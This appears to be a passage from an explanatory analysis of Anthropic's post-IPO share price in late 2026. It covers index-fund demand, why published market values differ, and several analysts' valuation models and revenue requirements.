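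Anthropic's shares recovered much more strongly than the market. On 27 November they rose 10.98% and the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). On the next trading day Anthropic rose 15.86% and the Nasdaq 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Other AI companies also recovered. In the week to 2 December, CoreWeave gained 23% and Nebius 18%, compared with 34% for Anthropic.

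Part of the demand probably came from index funds, which must buy shares in any company added to the index they track. The index company MSCI was due to add Anthropic at the close of trading on 30 November, the day of the 15.9% rise. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares in the offering (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

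Late on 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Funds with more than $800 billion track the index, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). The shares had risen 8% on 3 December before the announcement.

### Why published market values differ

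On 24 November, Reuters valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The same day, Dow Jones Market Data put its lowest value at $999.5 billion, according to *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026). The share prices used were $82.78 and $75.61, which differ by only 9%, so most of the gap came from the number of shares each source counted.

The next table applies two prices to three share counts. The last two counts are published market values divided by the share price.

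| Shares counted | Number, billion | Value at $83, $ billion | Multiple of annualized third-quarter revenue | Value at $121.04, $ billion | Multiple of annualized third-quarter revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sold in the offering | 1.127 | 94 | – | 136 | – |
| Outstanding | about 13.2 | 1,100 | 16 | 1,600 | 24 |
| Fully diluted | about 18.0 | 1,490 | 22 | 2,180 | 32 |

Outstanding shares are those that already exist. The fully diluted share count adds the shares that would exist if every option, award and convertible instrument became shares. Counting only Class A, the listed class, would give a number between the first two rows, because Class A includes more than the shares sold in the offering but excludes the non-voting Class N.

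The fully diluted count better reflects how much of the company a buyer will eventually own. If Anthropic made an annual profit of $100 billion, that would be $7.58 per outstanding share but only $5.56 per fully diluted share. Valuing the company on the fully diluted count slightly overstates its value, since employees usually pay something to turn options into shares.

The choice of revenue figure matters just as much. At $83 a share, the company's fully diluted value was 42 times revenue for the twelve months to September, 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue and 18 times the October run rate.

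Parekh used run rates to argue that Anthropic's revenue had grown enough to justify its valuation. The $2 trillion valuation in August was 31 times the revenue run rate at the time, while the $1.4 trillion valuation in November was only 17 times. By 3 December the ratio had risen to 27, reversing most of that decline.

In April, the prediction company FutureSearch (2026) published a median estimate of $643 billion for Anthropic's value after the first day of trading, or 21 times its run rate of $30 billion at the time. The actual value, based on outstanding shares, was $1.28 trillion, or 16 times the October run rate. The forecast was too low because Anthropic's revenue grew so much, even though investors paid less for each dollar of it.

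### What revenue the price requires

Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, suggests checking a valuation by multiplying 2028 revenue by a profit margin, then by the price investors pay for each dollar of profit. With revenue of $195 billion, the middle of the August forecast, and a hypothetical margin of 30%, Anthropic would earn $58.5 billion in 2028. The $83 price would then be about 25 times that profit.

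PitchBook's model, which Rolfes published on 9 June 2026, works backwards from the $965 billion valuation of the May funding round. It assumes that investors want a return of 12% a year and that free cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. At those rates, a company is worth about 11 times the following year's free cash flow. If Anthropic had $130 billion of free cash flow in 2030, it would be worth about $1.49 trillion then. To earn 12% a year, an investor would pay about $945 billion for it four years earlier, close to the May valuation.

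Rolfes concluded that a valuation of $965 billion required $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. If Anthropic kept 30% to 35% of revenue as free cash flow, it would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue. The other rows scale his figures up in proportion to the fully diluted value and ignore the months since June and the cash from the IPO.

| Valuation | Value, $ billion | Free cash flow needed in 2030, $ billion | Revenue needed in 2030, $ billion |
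| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 round | 965 | 120–135 | 345–450 |
| IPO price, $83 | 1,490 | 185–210 | 530–700 |
| 3 December, $121.04 | 2,180 | 270–305 | 775–1,015 |

On these assumptions, revenue must grow by 67% to 79% a year for four years from its third-quarter rate to justify $83. In Rolfes's optimistic scenario, with higher margins and revenue of $400 billion to $500 billion, the company would be worth $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion. Its value at the IPO price falls within that range, and its value at the December price is well above it.

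Rolfes called the third quarter the real test of margins because Anthropic would then pay SpaceX's full price for compute. By his method, which counts all compute as a direct cost, gross margin fell from 52% to 42%. That is within the 40% to 50% he considered necessary for a $965 billion valuation, but far below the 55% or more in his optimistic scenario.

Damodaran assumed a longer period of growth. He valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly its value at the IPO price, based on revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of about 27%, according to the Chinese outlet 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). Reaching that revenue would require growth of about 31% a year for ten years. His range for 2036 revenue was $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

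The first-half operating loss was $693 million, but Damodaran put it at over $8 billion. His figure is the net loss excluding the revaluation of the notes but including other financing charges. The mistake probably has little effect on his valuation, which depends on profits ten years away.

The finance author Ludovic Phalippou rejected such models in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026). He argued that their inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast those inputs for a company this new. PitchBook's model supports the first point. In that model, at a price of $83, Anthropic would need about $205 billion of free cash flow in 2030 if investors want a 12% annual return, but only about $149 billion if they accept 10%. The models are still useful for showing what a buyer has to assume at a given price.

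### The analysts' cases

Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Needham, a brokerage that did not work on the IPO, rated the shares a buy with a target of $150. That price values the company at about $2.7 trillion, fully diluted, or 40 times annualized third-quarter revenue. But analysts usually set targets for a year ahead. If quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion, as it did in the third quarter, annualized revenue will be about $154 billion by the third quarter of 2027. The target would then be 17.5 times revenue, a lower ratio than at the IPO price, so the target doesn't depend on growth returning to its early 2026 rates.

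The growth in large customers also supports the optimists' view. According to Damodaran, about 1,900 customers now spend more than $1 million a year, up from fewer than 100 a year before the filing. Compute takes a much smaller share of revenue than it did a year ago, despite the increase in the third quarter.

By 2 December, 14 analysts recommended buying the shares and three were neutral, and the average price target was $131.09, according to *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026). On the first day of trading, the average target had been about $116 and only five analysts had recommended buying.

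The research firm New Constructs calculated that Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion, and that a $2 trillion valuation would require profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035, according to *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026). Twice Nvidia's profit in its last fiscal year is about $240 billion. Anthropic's highest quarterly operating profit was $974 million, or $3.9 billion at an annual rate.

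The comparison rightly shows how far Anthropic still has to go, but a $144 billion valuation looks too low. Anthropic held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so that valuation would put the business itself at only about $12 billion. That makes sense only if the compute commitments turn out to be a heavy burden.

Cape Fear Advisors made a more careful case against a $2 trillion valuation, using its two scenarios for next year's revenue. In the lower scenario, about $82 billion, a buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year even if revenue then grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds. In the higher scenario, about $193 billion, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9%. By the same arithmetic, a buyer at $83 would earn about 3 percentage points more a year in either scenario. The lower scenario is unlikely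 because the October run rate was already $81 billion, so sales would have to stop growing almost at once.

Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX warned that a slowdown in data-centre construction, which is outside Anthropic's control, would slow the company's development. Delays would also be expensive, because Anthropic would have to keep renting short-term compute, which cost it $5.0 billion in the third quarter.

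### What the share price can establish

A higher share price lets Anthropic raise the same amount of money by issuing fewer shares. At $83, it raised $117.6 billion by issuing about 1.4 billion shares, roughly 8% of the fully diluted count. A high price therefore makes the compute commitments easier to finance, even if the forecasts behind that price later prove wrong.

The share price is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's sales or costs. It rose 64% from its low in late November to 3 December, adding about $850 billion to the company's fully diluted value, but Anthropic published no new quarterly accounts in that time. Investors had changed their expectations about the future or had to buy shares to track an index.

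Few of Anthropic's shares can be traded yet. The offering covered about 8.5% of the shares outstanding, employees could sell only 10% of theirs on the first day, and lock-ups of up to 180 days prevent many other owners from selling. The price therefore mostly reflects the views of buyers and a small group of sellers.
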